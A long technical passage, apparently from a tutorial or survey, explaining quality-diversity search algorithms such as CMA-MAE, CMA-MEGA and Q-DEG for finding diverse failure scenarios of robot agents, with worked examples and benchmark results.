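| 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 87.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 93.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 93.75 | 6.25 | 96.875 | 0 |

In CMA-ME, the improvement credited for hitting the cell drops to zero after one hit. In CMA-MAE with a learning rate of α = 0.5, it halves with each hit, so the emitter can keep optimising nearby for longer. The improvement falls more slowly at smaller learning rates, halving after about 7 hits with α = 0.1 and after 69 with α = 0.01.

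A new scenario only has to beat the threshold, so it can replace a better one. After the first candidate in the table, a scenario scoring 60 would replace the one scoring 100. Implementations therefore keep a separate collection of the best scenario in each cell, which is the one a tester should read.

At α = 0 the thresholds never move, so every scenario's improvement is f(θ) − t₀. Subtracting the same constant from all scores leaves their order unchanged, so the emitter behaves like CMA-ES restarted from elites, which is the optimising emitter of CMA-ME. At α = 1 the threshold moves to the score of the newest occupant, which is also the best so far, so Δ becomes the improvement over the elite.

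To reproduce CMA-ME's two-stage ranking exactly, t₀ must also be a large negative number, so that any scenario that fills an empty cell ranks above any that improves an occupied one. The starting threshold then has the same effect as the bonus K in the modified objective J₂. With t₀ = −201, scenario A from the earlier example, which scores 5 and fills an empty cell, gets an improvement of 206. With t₀ = 0, the ranking is the single-stage order B, A, C. The equivalence also assumes that CMA-ME restarts only under CMA-ES's own stopping rules and updates its Gaussian from the top half of the ranking.

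### Why the search spreads out on a plateau

Suppose all scenarios in a region score the same value C. After k hits, a cell's threshold is

t = C − (C − t₀)·(1 − α)^k,

so the next scenario there has an improvement of (C − t₀)·(1 − α)^k. This depends only on how often the search has hit the cell, and it shrinks with every hit. Ranking by improvement then amounts to ranking cells from least to most visited, and the emitter drifts towards the parts of the archive it has sampled least. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this density descent. The threshold gets ever closer to C without reaching it, so every scenario on the plateau still counts as an improvement and the emitter always has something to learn from.

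With joystick timeouts, t₀ = 0 and α = 0.1, a scenario that times out has an improvement of 10 in an unvisited cell, 5.9 in a cell with five earlier timeouts and 1.2 in a cell with twenty. A 6-second scenario in an unvisited cell therefore outranks a timeout in a cell that has already had five. The search stays among the timeouts for a while, then moves on to milder scenarios, and may find further timeouts beyond them.

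The proof covers only a constant objective. Fontaine and Nikolaidis conjecture that the same drift appears on other objectives once the thresholds have nearly caught up with the best scores. In practice, the samples of a generation have to fall into different cells, since scenarios in equally visited cells still tie. The plateau also has to lie above t₀. Otherwise, its scenarios never beat the threshold, so the thresholds never rise and the search gets no direction from them.

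t₀ can therefore serve as a filter. On objectives scaled from 0 to 100, raising it from 0 to 80 cut coverage from 84% to 44% on the sphere function and from 81% to 11% on Rastrigin, because the search stopped exploring regions with lower scores. Lowering it to −80 made little difference. A tester who cares only about severe failures could raise t₀, but would lose the mild scenarios that can serve as stepping stones.

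### Results on benchmark functions

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested the method on the distorted benchmark from the CMA-ME paper, with 100 parameters, two measures and an archive of 100 by 100 cells. They added a "plateau" objective, which is constant inside the allowed range and decreases outside it. Each run used 15 emitters, each drawing 36 samples per generation, for 10,000 generations, or 5.4 million evaluations. The table gives coverage, then QD-score divided by the number of cells, both averaged over 20 runs.

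| Algorithm | Sphere | Rastrigin | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 50.8%; 41.6 | 47.9%; 31.4 | 47.1%; 47.1 |
| MAP-Elites with line mutation | 60.4%; 49.1 | 56.5%; 38.3 | 52.2%; 52.2 |
| CMA-ME, CMA-ES restarts only | 42.8%; 36.5 | 53.1%; 38.0 | 34.5%; 34.5 |
| CMA-ME, usual rules | 55.1%; 45.1 | 53.0%; 35.1 | 51.1%; 51.1 |
| CMA-MAE (α = 0.01) | 83.3%; 64.9 | 80.5%; 52.7 | 79.3%; 79.3 |

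The paper's main comparison uses the weaker version of CMA-ME to separate the effect of the ranking from that of restarts. For a tester choosing between algorithms, the version with its usual restart and selection rules is the fairer comparison. That version covers 51% of the plateau, about as much as MAP-Elites with the line mutation, so without thresholds, learning a covariance gave no advantage there. CMA-MAE still covers 28 percentage points more. The gap was much smaller on the planar arm, where only about 80.2% of the cells were reachable and CMA-MAE covered 79.2% against 75.9% for CMA-ME.

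The exact learning rate (α) mattered little between 0.001 and 0.1. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 all gave between 76% and 84% coverage on the sphere and plateau functions. Coverage fell to 6% on the sphere and 19% on the plateau at α = 0, and to 44% and 34% at α = 1.

CMA-ME beat MAP-Elites on this benchmark in its original paper but loses to it on the sphere here, because the archive is coarser. With 500 by 500 cells an emitter keeps finding new ones, whereas with 100 by 100 the nearby cells fill up quickly and the improvements change faster than CMA-ES can adapt. CMA-MAE can compensate through α. If an archive has r times as many cells, each cell gets about 1/r as many hits, and the learning rate

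α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)^r

makes the thresholds rise at the same overall pace. Going from 100 by 100 to 200 by 200 cells turns 0.01 into 0.0394. With this correction, CMA-MAE performed about equally well at 25 resolutions. The correction failed on the distorted functions with 1,000 parameters and fewer than 200 by 200 cells, where whole generations landed in a single cell.

These benchmarks give little evidence about budgets as small as the joystick study's 10,000 scenarios. Nikolaidis reports that his group searched for joystick failures using CMA-MAE with α = 0.1 and a learned model of the simulator. The search again found timeouts among users who steered almost perfectly, but none when the objects were far enough apart, however noisy the input. He shows a comparison with uniform sampling, which does not show how much the thresholds contributed.

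### Cheaper covariance for many parameters

CMA-MAE keeps the full covariance matrix of CMA-ES, so the computation per sample grows with the square of the number of parameters. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) presents three variants that replace the matrix but keep the threshold rule. LM-MA-MAE describes the distribution with a few direction vectors, 40 in the paper's experiments. sep-CMA-MAE keeps only the diagonal, so it learns how far to vary each parameter but not which ones to vary together. OpenAI-MAE fixes the shape of the Gaussian and moves only its mean.

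On the sphere function with 1,000 parameters, two million evaluations on one processor core took 196 minutes with the full matrix, 13 with LM-MA-MAE, 4 with sep-CMA-MAE and under 3 with OpenAI-MAE. On the sphere and arm benchmarks, sep-CMA-MAE and LM-MA-MAE produced archives at least about as good as those of the full-matrix original. OpenAI-MAE did worse, filling only 1% of the cells on the 100-parameter sphere. In a small maze task with a 138-parameter neural network, the four algorithms did not differ significantly.

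Tjanaka and colleagues then trained neural networks with about 20,000 parameters to control four simulated walking robots, using one million evaluations per run. In all four tasks, f rewarded fast walking. LM-MA-MAE and sep-CMA-MAE both reached higher QD-scores than PGA-ME, a leading method based on reinforcement learning, on two robots, about the same on a third, and less than 40% of its score on the fourth. Both took less than half as long to run as PGA-ME on all four. Changing α in sep-CMA-MAE from 0.001 to 1, which removes the gradual threshold, roughly halved the QD-score on three robots but made no difference on the Half-Cheetah robot, so the benefit of thresholds depends on the task.

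Failure searches rarely need these savings, because a slow simulator takes far longer than the matrix arithmetic. A diagonal matrix might still help the search adapt from fewer scenarios, because for 25 parameters it has only 25 numbers to learn, compared with 325 for the full matrix. However, it cannot represent a pattern such as two bottles that have to move sideways together to stay aligned.

### Q-DEG and the failures of robot models

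Zhao and colleagues apply CMA-MAE directly to failures, searching for environments that defeat current vision-language-action models for robots. Their method, Quality Diversity for Diverse Environment Generation (Q-DEG), tests the models on ten simulated tasks, such as picking up the bowl next to the plate. Fifteen of the 25 scenario parameters set the camera's position and angle, the light's position, and the colours of the table background and reflections. The other ten are object coordinates. A repair step moves objects back if their positions would contradict the instruction, and the search subtracts the size of that change from the improvement.

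Q-DEG takes its measures from the model under test. At the start of each rollout, it records the activations of the last hidden layer before the action output (1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model) and averages them over the four rollouts. These policy embeddings are meant to describe how the model represents a scene, so scenes that it represents differently should expose different weaknesses. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduces each embedding to two numbers, which serve as the axes of an archive of 100 by 100 cells. The two directions capture only about half of the variance among 32 sample environments close to the default scene, and neither has a clear meaning to a designer, unlike a measure such as the distance between two bottles.

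Q-DEG runs four rollouts per environment and scores the environment as zero if all four fail, so the only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Zhao and colleagues adopted thresholds because, with such coarse scores, most candidates would tie with the elite or show no improvement over it. Suppose the first environment in a cell scores 0.75 and the second 0.5. The second is worse than the elite, but with α = 0.1 the threshold has risen only to 0.075, so the second still has an improvement of 0.425 and raises the threshold to 0.1175. These intermediate threshold values distinguish cells that often produce failures from cells that produced one.

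Gradual thresholds also reduce the effect of chance. If an agent that fails half the time in an environment happens to fail in three of four rollouts, an elite-based rule immediately sets the threshold to 0.75, whereas a gradual threshold moves only a tenth of the way there. Unlike an average, the gradual threshold changes only when a score exceeds it, so repeated scores that are high by chance will still push it up.

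The rule for hopeless environments also makes Q-DEG favour environments of middling difficulty. The score is the share of the four rollouts that fail, except that the rule sets it to 0 when all four fail. If each rollout fails independently with probability p, the expected score is p − p⁴, which is highest at p ≈ 0.63. An environment in which the model fails nine times out of ten has an expected score of 0.24, about the same as one in which it fails one time in four. This suits Q-DEG's aim of collecting successful runs for training, but a tester looking for the most reliable failures would need a different score.

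It also creates a plateau where the thresholds don't help. The plateau would have to lie above t₀, but the thresholds start at 0 and hopeless environments score 0. An emitter that drifts into a region where the model always fails is therefore not steered towards less visited cells. Q-DEG handles this by restarting from the worst environment in a random occupied cell whenever no candidate in a generation shows a positive improvement.

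Each method ran its 3,200 rollouts in generations of eight environments. Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with CMA-ES and with "randomisation", which draws environments from a fixed, narrow Gaussian around the default scene. They measured diversity by passing the first image of each environment through DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and averaging the distances between all pairs. Q-DEG's environments were the most diverse on all three robot models. Randomisation stayed close to the default scene and caused few failures in the two stronger models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Uniform sampling over the full ranges found 29 usable environments for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5.

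The diversity score is a useful check because the search did not optimise it. But it measures appearance, and changing the background colour alters an image but may not change why the robot fails.

Zhao and colleagues also set aside a fifth of the usable environments from each method and ran the unmodified models four times on each environment. The table gives the success rates.

| Environments | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
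|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Found by randomisation | 29% | 56% | 77% |
| Found by CMA-ES | 28% | 46% | 55% |
| Found by Q-DEG | 55% | 47% | 38% |

Q-DEG found the hardest environments for π0.5, the most robust of the three models, but clearly the easiest for π0-FAST. Its environments were more diverse for all three models, but whether they were also harder depended on the model. The 77% for randomisation also shows the risk of using few rollouts. An environment counted as usable only if the model had failed at least once in four tries, a success rate of at most 75%, so some of those failures were probably luck.

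Fine-tuning the models on their own successful runs in Q-DEG's environments raised their average success over the four test sets from 52% to 56%, 61% to 79% and 67% to 81%. These gains were larger than those from fine-tuning on either baseline's runs.

The archive stays almost empty, since the 800 environments that the budget allows can fill at most 8% of the 10,000 cells. Zhao and colleagues imply, but do not state, that each task has its own archive, since they keep the instruction fixed during the search and fit the two embedding directions separately for each task. If the ten tasks also share the 3,200 rollouts, each archive receives 80 environments on average and is at most 0.8% full. Such an archive can list varied failures but cannot map where the model fails, because nearly every empty cell is one the search never tried.

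With so few environments, most cells get at most one or two hits, so their thresholds barely rise. The thresholds can matter only where many candidates fall into the same cells, which is plausible for an emitter that starts with a narrow Gaussian. Zhao and colleagues did not run Q-DEG with CMA-ME's ranking, so their results support the archive-based search as a whole but do not show how much the thresholds add.

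### Learning the threshold when there are many measures

Storing one threshold per cell works badly with many measures. An archive of 10,000 cells can divide each of two measures into 100 intervals, but each of ten measures into only about 2.5. Scenarios that differ noticeably then share a cell and a threshold. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* shows this for CMA-MAE on the distorted sphere benchmark with ten measures, where the 540 samples of a generation eventually fell into about 30 cells.

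Discount Model Search replaces the table of thresholds with a neural network that takes a scenario's measures and returns a threshold. Two scenarios in the same cell can then have different thresholds, so the emitter's ranking can reflect which one is closer to an unexplored region. The archive still keeps the best scenario per cell, but it no longer guides the ranking. After each generation, the algorithm trains the network on targets that follow CMA-MAE's rule. If a scenario's score f is above the network's current output t, the target is (1 − α)·t + α·f. Otherwise, the target is t.

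The training data also need "empty points", the centres of unoccupied cells, with the minimum score as their target. Without them, training on explored regions made the network return arbitrary high thresholds in places the search had never visited. High thresholds mean low improvements, so the emitters would have avoided the places they were supposed to explore.

The table gives coverage on the distorted benchmark with 100 parameters, averaged over 20 runs. The flat objective is constant everywhere.

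| Objective and number of measures | Discount Model Search | CMA-MAE | MAP-Elites with line mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, 2 | 95.9% | 81.0% | 60.4% |
| Sphere, 10 | 89.2% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Sphere, 20 | 96.0% | 9.1% | 65.9% |
| Sphere, 50 | 87.0% | 24.2% | 55.8% |
| Flat, 2 | 79.0% | 56.8% | 45.1% |
| Flat, 10 | 79.8% | 15.6% | 7.6% |

With ten or more measures on the sphere, CMA-MAE does worse than even simple mutation, so its thresholds are a poor choice there unless the algorithm learns them. The version with learned thresholds also did better with two measures, where the cells are small.

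Measures can be whole images. The user supplies a set of images, each the centre of a cell, and the search looks for solutions that resemble them. When the task was to arrange triangles to look like items of clothing, Discount Model Search covered 72% of the cells and CMA-MAE 64%. With handwritten digits, both covered more than 99% and their QD-scores did not differ significantly, possibly because errors in the network obscure the small score differences that matter once the archive is full. On a harder task, generating faces of hikers to match 10,000 landscape photographs, Discount Model Search covered 3.8% and CMA-MAE 1.6%.

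None of these tasks involved failures, but Q-DEG would be a natural place to try a learned threshold, since it compresses thousands of activations into two numbers to keep its archive manageable. Zhao and colleagues call this compression a limitation and suggest a quality-diversity method that doesn't need cells. The obstacle to learning a threshold is that Q-DEG could test few environments. In the benchmark runs that exposed CMA-MAE's weakness, one generation contained 540 solutions, about two thirds of all the environments Q-DEG could test for one robot model.

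## Using gradients of the objective and the measures

CMA-ME and CMA-MAE use samples to learn which parameter changes help, and the number of simulations this takes rises steeply with the number of parameters. Gradients give this information directly. The objective's gradient ∇f points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and each measure's gradient ∇mⱼ does the same for mⱼ. Differentiable quality diversity (DQD) is quality-diversity search in which all these gradients are available. Fontaine and Nikolaidis defined the problem in 2021 and proposed the first algorithms for it.

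### One step, worked through

With k measures, the step from a scenario θ is

θ′ = θ + c₀∇f + c₁∇m₁ + … + cₖ∇mₖ.

The coefficient c₀ sets how far the step goes towards a higher objective, which in failure search means a worse failure. Each other coefficient sets how far the step goes along one measure, up if it is positive and down if it is negative.

In an example with two parameters, the objective is f = 100 − θ₁² − θ₂² and the single measure is m = θ₁. At θ = (3, 4), the objective is 75 and the measure is 3. The gradients are ∇f = (−6, −8) and ∇m = (1, 0). Dividing each by its length gives (−0.6, −0.8) and (1, 0). Adding these two vectors to θ with different coefficients gives different points in parameter space.

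| c₀ | c₁ | Step | New scenario | Objective | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (2.4, 3.2) | 84.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.4, −0.8) | (3.4, 3.2) | 78.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 2 | (1.4, −0.8) | (4.4, 3.2) | 70.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 | −1 | (−1.6, −0.8) | (1.4, 3.2) | 87.8 | 1.4 |

With c₁ = 1, the step raises both the objective and the measure. With c₁ = 2, it moves further along the measure but gives up some of the objective, which is still worthwhile if the step lands in an empty cell.

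Without the division by length, the coefficients (1, 1) would give a step of (−5, −8). The measure would fall from 3 to −2 despite its positive coefficient, because the objective's gradient is ten times as long. On a bowl-shaped objective, this imbalance grows with distance from the optimum because the objective's gradient gets longer. In Fontaine and Nikolaidis's tests with random coefficients, normalising raised coverage from 67% to 92% on the sphere function, from 26% to 77% on Rastrigin and from 7% to 44% on the planar arm. On the arm, the objective's gradient had a length of about 0.01 and the measures' gradients about 100, so without normalisation the objective had almost no effect on the search.

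### OMG-MEGA and CMA-MEGA

The simpler of the two algorithms, OMG-MEGA, is MAP-Elites with a different mutation. It picks a random elite, draws the k + 1 coefficients from a Gaussian of fixed width, and takes the step above with |c₀| in place of c₀, so the objective's gradient always pushes upwards. (MEGA stands for "MAP-Elites via a Gradient Arborescence", an arborescence being a tree that branches outwards from its root.)

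CMA-MEGA uses CMA-ES to learn which coefficients are useful. It keeps a current scenario θ and a Gaussian over the coefficients. Each iteration runs as follows.

1. Evaluate θ, compute and normalise all gradients there, and offer θ to the archive.
2. Draw λ coefficient vectors from the Gaussian. Each gives a candidate step and hence a candidate scenario.
3. Evaluate the candidates without computing their gradients, and offer them to the archive.
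4. Rank the candidates by archive improvement, with CMA-ME's two-stage rule.
5. Average the candidate steps, giving the top-ranked ones the largest weights, and move θ along this combined step, scaled by a learning rate η.
6. Update the mean and covariance of the coefficients as in CMA-ES.
7. If nothing in the iteration changed the archive, restart from a random elite with a fresh Gaussian.

In this algorithm c₀ can be negative, so the search may accept a lower objective to reach new cells.

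CMA-ES now searches over only k + 1 coefficients. With two measures, there are three coefficients, and their covariance matrix has six distinct entries however many parameters a scenario has. CMA-ME's matrix has about half a million for 1,000 parameters. All candidates lie in the three-dimensional slice through θ that the gradients span. Leaving out other directions loses little locally, because a small step at right angles to the slice barely changes the objective or the measures. The learned Gaussian also stays useful as θ moves, since a positive c₁ still pushes candidates toward higher values of the first measure after the algorithm computes new gradients.

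CMA-MEGA also computes gradients only once per iteration, while OMG-MEGA computes them for every parent it mutates. When f and m are neural networks, computing a gradient can take more compute than evaluating a solution. For this reason, Fontaine and Nikolaidis did not run OMG-MEGA on their image task.

In 2022, Fontaine and Nikolaidis added CMA-MAE's gradually rising acceptance thresholds to create CMA-MAEGA, which ranks candidates by their improvement over those thresholds. With α = 0, it optimises only f, and the measure gradients just provide extra directions to try.

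### The 2021 benchmarks

The 2021 study used four tasks, none of which searched for failures. Two used the distorted benchmark from the CMA-ME paper, now with 1,000 parameters, and one used a planar arm with 1,000 joints. In the fourth, the search varied the 512 input numbers of StyleGAN, a neural network that generates faces. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, supplied the objective ("Elon Musk with short hair") and two measures, for red hair and blue eyes.

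Each algorithm ran for 10,000 iterations with 36 samples per iteration. CMA-MEGA also made one evaluation with gradients per iteration. The archives had 100 by 100 cells, or 200 by 200 for the faces. The table gives coverage, then QD-score divided by the number of cells, averaged over 20 runs (five for the faces). The algorithm in the row "objective gradient only" alternates line mutation with steps along ∇f.

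| Algorithm | Sphere | Rastrigin | Arm | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1.17%; 1.04 | 1.72%; 1.18 | 8.06%; 1.97 | 23.15%; 13.88 |
| MAP-Elites with line mutation | 14.32%; 12.21 | 11.79%; 8.12 | 35.79%; 33.51 | 25.73%; 16.54 |
| CMA-ME | 1.21%; 1.08 | 1.76%; 1.21 | 56.95%; 55.98 | 26.18%; 18.96 |
| Objective gradient only | 17.41%; 15.01 | 8.85%; 6.10 | 60.28%; 59.66 | not run |
| OMG-MEGA | 92.09%; 71.58 | 77.00%; 55.90 | 44.13%; 44.12 | not run |
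| CMA-MEGA | 100%; 75.29 | 100%; 62.54 | 74.18%; 74.18 | 8.61%; 5.36 |
| CMA-MEGA with Adam | 100%; 75.30 | 100%; 62.58 | 73.82%; 73.82 | 30.73%; 21.82 |

More evaluations do not easily close the gap on the sphere. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis gave the gradient-free algorithms a hundred times as many iterations, or 36 million evaluations, line mutation covered 41% and CMA-ME covered 6%.

The benchmark is close to ideal for gradients, though. Each measure is a sum of 500 parameters, so anywhere within the normal range its gradient points straight at the edge of the archive. This gives the search the shared direction that CMA-ME has to learn from samples. The objective's gradient alone helped little because the hard part of the task is moving through measure space. OMG-MEGA tends to overshoot the edges because its steps don't shrink as it approaches them, while CMA-MEGA learns to shorten its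 steps.

The arm results show why the coefficients need to adapt. OMG-MEGA reached the extremes of the measure space but left gaps between them, and it did worse than CMA-ME, which uses no gradients. Good arm postures lie close together in parameter space, so following the objective and then randomly perturbing the result filled more cells. CMA-MEGA did best, with 74% coverage, where the maximum possible was 78.5%.

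In the 2022 comparison, thresholds could add little coverage with 100 parameters. CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA both filled every cell on the sphere, Rastrigin and plateau functions. On a 100-joint arm, where the maximum possible coverage was about 80.2%, CMA-MAEGA reached 79.4% and CMA-MEGA 75.3%.

### Badly conditioned problems

On the faces, plain CMA-MEGA did much worse than random mutation. Updating θ with the Adam optimiser instead raised its coverage from 8.61% to 30.73%. Fontaine and Nikolaidis conjecture that the mapping from StyleGAN's inputs to CLIP's scores is badly conditioned, meaning that the scores change far more sharply in some directions than in others. If so, the gradient points almost entirely along the steep directions, and a step long enough to make progress in a shallow direction overshoots in a steep one.

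Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. This evens out differences in steepness between parameters, but not between directions that combine several parameters. CMA-ES can even out both, because its covariance matrix can stretch the search along any direction. The 2022 results on StyleGAN, which used a different text prompt, fit this explanation. CMA-MAE, which doesn't use gradients, covered 25.1%, compared with 23.8% for CMA-MAEGA and 22.6% for CMA-MEGA with Adam.

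The ranking changed on StyleGAN2, a later version with better-conditioned inputs. The search was over 9,216 numbers, too many for CMA-MAE's full covariance matrix, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis left CMA-MAE out. CMA-MAEGA reached 18.6% coverage, CMA-MEGA 14.9% and MAP-Elites with line mutation 8.8%. The gradient-free algorithms also drifted away from the inputs the network was trained on, which the objective penalized.

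Scenario parameters can easily be badly conditioned too. Moving a bottle by a centimetre may decide whether a robot fails, while a large change in background colour may have no effect. Rescaling the parameters beforehand reduces this difference, but only if the tester knows roughly how sensitive the system is to each one.

### Scenarios made of discrete choices

Many scenario parameters are discrete choices, such as which object lies on the table or which instruction the robot receives, so a gradient step would end up between two options. In *Gradient-Informed Quality Diversity for the Illumination of Discrete Spaces*, Boige, Richard and colleagues (2023) found that a version of OMG-MEGA that moves to the nearest valid option after each gradient step did worse than random mutation on two of their three tasks.

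Their own method, ME-GIDE, uses the gradient to decide which choice to change. Suppose a solution has several positions, each with K options. As in OMG-MEGA, the algorithm draws random coefficients and combines the objective and the measures into one function g. It represents each position by K numbers, with a 1 for the current option and 0 for the others. The estimated effect of switching position i to option k is then

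δ(i, k) = (slope of g for option k) − (slope of g for the current option).

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible switch. Testing every switch directly would take about 524,000 evaluations in one of the tasks, where an image has 1,024 positions with 512 options each.

The algorithm then picks one switch at random, with probability proportional to exp(δ/T). If three switches have estimated gains of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of T = 1 gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, while T = 0.5 gives 87%, 12% and 2%. A suitable T depends on the problem and may change during the search. The user therefore sets how random the choice should be, from 0 (always pick the switch with the highest estimated gain) to 1 (ignore the gradient), and the algorithm adjusts T to match.

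ME-GIDE reached a higher QD-score than random mutation and an adapted CMA-ME on designing proteins, drawing digits in black-and-white pixels, and searching the discrete codes of an image generator. It also beat an adapted OMG-MEGA except on the digits. In a check on 1,000 random image codes, the estimated and true effects of a switch had an average correlation of 0.59, so the estimates are rough but informative. The method still needs f and m to be defined at points between the discrete options, which is natural for a neural network that takes lists of numbers as input but not for a simulator that loads either a cup or a bottle.

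### Replacing the archive with a smooth score

CMA-MEGA uses gradients to propose scenarios, but the archive that ranks them has hard cell borders. Moving a scenario within its cell earns nothing unless f changes, so the search can't follow the gradient of the QD-score itself. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, replace the cells with a score that varies smoothly. Each scenario θᵢ contributes to every point s of the measure space, and its contribution fades with distance:

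v(s) = maxᵢ f(θᵢ)·exp(−‖s − m(θᵢ)‖² / 2σ²).

The Soft QD-score is the integral of v over the whole measure space. As σ shrinks towards zero, this score approaches the ordinary QD-score on a very fine archive, up to a constant factor.

The integral is hard to compute, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises a lower bound, here without its constant factor:

Σᵢ f(θᵢ) − Σ_{i<j} √(f(θᵢ)·f(θⱼ))·exp(−‖m(θᵢ) − m(θⱼ)‖² / γ²).

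The first sum rewards high objectives, and the second penalises pairs with similar measures. Two scenarios that each score 80 together contribute 80 if their measures are identical, about 131 if the measures are γ apart, and about 159 if they are 2γ apart. Weak scenarios receive small penalties, so they tend to improve first and spread out later. A larger γ gives more diversity and lower objectives.

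SQUAD starts with a fixed number of random solutions and updates them with Adam, computing the penalty only for each solution's nearest neighbours. When Hedayatian and Nikolaidis removed the penalty in an image task, the QD-score fell from about 5,070 to 90, apparently because nearly all solutions converged to the same image.

On the Rastrigin benchmark with 1,024 parameters, CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA slightly outperformed SQUAD when there were four measures. SQUAD did better on average with eight and sixteen measures, where a fixed number of cells divides the space too coarsely, although its lead over CMA-MAEGA in QD-score was not statistically significant.

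### One objective for each target behaviour

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, also drop the cells. They scatter a large number of target points s₁, s₂, …, s_M over the measure space, for example 10,000, and give each target its own objective to minimise:

vⱼ(θ) = −f(θ)·exp(−‖sⱼ − m(θ)‖² / γ²).

No single scenario can do well on all the targets, so the search looks for a much smaller set of scenarios in which each target has at least one good match. The simplest way to score a set is to add up the best value for each target, which approximates the Soft QD-score with its sign reversed. An alternative is to score the set by the target with the worst match, so that no region is neglected.

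Both scores need smoothing. A minimum passes its gradient only to the scenario that currently serves a target best, so the others receive no guidance. Lin and colleagues replace it with a smooth version,

−μ·log(exp(−a₁/μ) + exp(−a₂/μ) + …),

which approaches the true minimum of a₁, a₂, … as μ shrinks. They smooth the maximum in the worst-target score in the same way. Without smoothing, that score led to practically identical solutions in a task where coloured circles had to reproduce a target picture.

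The table compares both approaches with CMA-MAEGA on this five-measure circle task and on two StyleGAN2 tasks. It gives coverage, then QD-score. Lin and colleagues took the StyleGAN2 figures for CMA-MAEGA and SQUAD from the earlier paper.

| Algorithm | Circles, 5 measures | StyleGAN2, 2 measures | StyleGAN2, 7 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MAEGA | 5.8%; 4,589 | 15.9%; 6,820 | 0.9%; 390 |
| SQUAD | 5.7%; 5,086 | 32.4%; 13,410 | 6.0%; 2,550 |
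| Smoothed sum over targets | 6.3%; 5,628 | 12.5%; 6,260 | 3.7%; 3,080 |
| Smoothed worst target | 6.3%; 5,678 | 11.5%; 7,380 | 3.6%; 2,950 |

SQUAD's advantage is clearest on StyleGAN2 with two measures, where it had about twice the coverage and QD-score of CMA-MAEGA. With seven measures, the target-based methods had the highest QD-scores, but they did poorly on a metric that combines a set's diversity with its average objective. On that metric, the smoothed sum scored 19, CMA-MAEGA 99 and SQUAD 151. The QD-score counts only the best solution in each cell, so a set can have a high QD-score even if many of its solutions are poor.

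In Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's runs on the two-measure task, CMA-MEGA, which doesn't use thresholds, reached a QD-score of 8,700, higher than CMA-MAEGA, which uses them. The 2022 study found the opposite order on the same kind of task, so when gradients are available, the benefit of thresholds seems to depend on the set-up.

Both approaches return a small set of scenarios without a map of cells, which could suit a tester who wants a test suite of fixed size. However, they require more gradients, since they compute gradients for every scenario in the set at every update, whereas CMA-MEGA computes gradients at one scenario and then tries 36 candidates.

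### What an agent simulator would have to provide

None of these experiments searched for an agent's failures, and simulators used to test agents rarely supply the gradients. To compute ∇f, the tester has to trace the effect of a small parameter change through the whole run, including the physics, the camera images and every decision of the system under test. Many simulators don't support this, and some agents are available only as black boxes. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis name the need for differentiable functions as a limitation of their method, as do Lin and colleagues.

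Even an exact gradient may be useless. ∇f is zero throughout a region of joystick timeouts, and it is zero almost everywhere if f is a failure rate over a few rollouts. The completion time may also jump at the boundary where the robot switches to the wrong bottle, and the gradient on either side does not indicate the jump.

The measures can be easier to differentiate than the objective. In the main joystick setting, both measures are simple formulas of the scenario parameters, so a tester could derive their gradients by hand, without a simulator, leaving only ∇f unavailable. The measure gradients alone would probably still improve coverage, since CMA-MEGA filled its archive on the plateau benchmark while relying almost entirely on them. Q-DEG's measures, however, come from the robot model's internal activations, so their gradients would have to pass through the image renderer and the model.

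The evaluation budget is another obstacle. The 2021 runs of CMA-MEGA used 370,000 evaluations each. The joystick study's 10,000 scenarios would be enough for 270 iterations of CMA-MEGA, and Q-DEG's 800 environments would be enough for 21. If the simulator gives no gradients, a search can take them from a learned surrogate model or estimate them from additional simulations, which uses more of the budget.

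## Estimating gradients when the simulator gives none

A tester whose simulator returns only scores can still run CMA-MEGA by estimating gradients from extra simulations. The alternative is a differentiable physics simulator, which computes derivatives of its own output. Most of the evidence on both methods comes from training robot controllers and fitting physical models, which vary different things than a failure search does.

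### Where exact gradients break down

An exact gradient has to be calculated through every step of a run, and contact between bodies often disrupts that calculation. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable physics simulators, describes three difficulties. First, touching bodies can stick, slide or separate, and the derivative can change abruptly when contact switches between these modes. Second, a small parameter change can shift the moment of an impact or prevent it altogether, so the outcome can jump. Third, the final state may not depend on the parameter. If a ball comes to rest at the same spot on a table from a range of drop heights, the derivative of its final position with respect to height is zero because of the physics, so better software can't change it.

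Learned policies add further obstacles to computing gradients. A neural network has derivatives, but a tester needs its weights to compute them, and a policy that chooses between discrete actions also introduces discontinuities.

### Estimates from perturbed runs

The simplest estimate is a forward difference, which changes one parameter at a time by a small amount h:

∂f/∂θᵢ ≈ (f(θ + h·eᵢ) − f(θ)) / h,

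where eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. This takes n + 1 simulations per gradient: 10 for the nine parameters of the joystick task, 26 for Q-DEG's 25, and about 20,000 for a neural network with 20,000 weights.

Evolution strategies perturb all parameters at once. They draw λ random vectors εᵢ from N(0, I), simulate each perturbed scenario, and average the perturbations, weighted by their scores:

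∇f(θ) ≈ (1/(λσ))·(f(θ + σε₁)·ε₁ + … + f(θ + σε_λ)·ε_λ).

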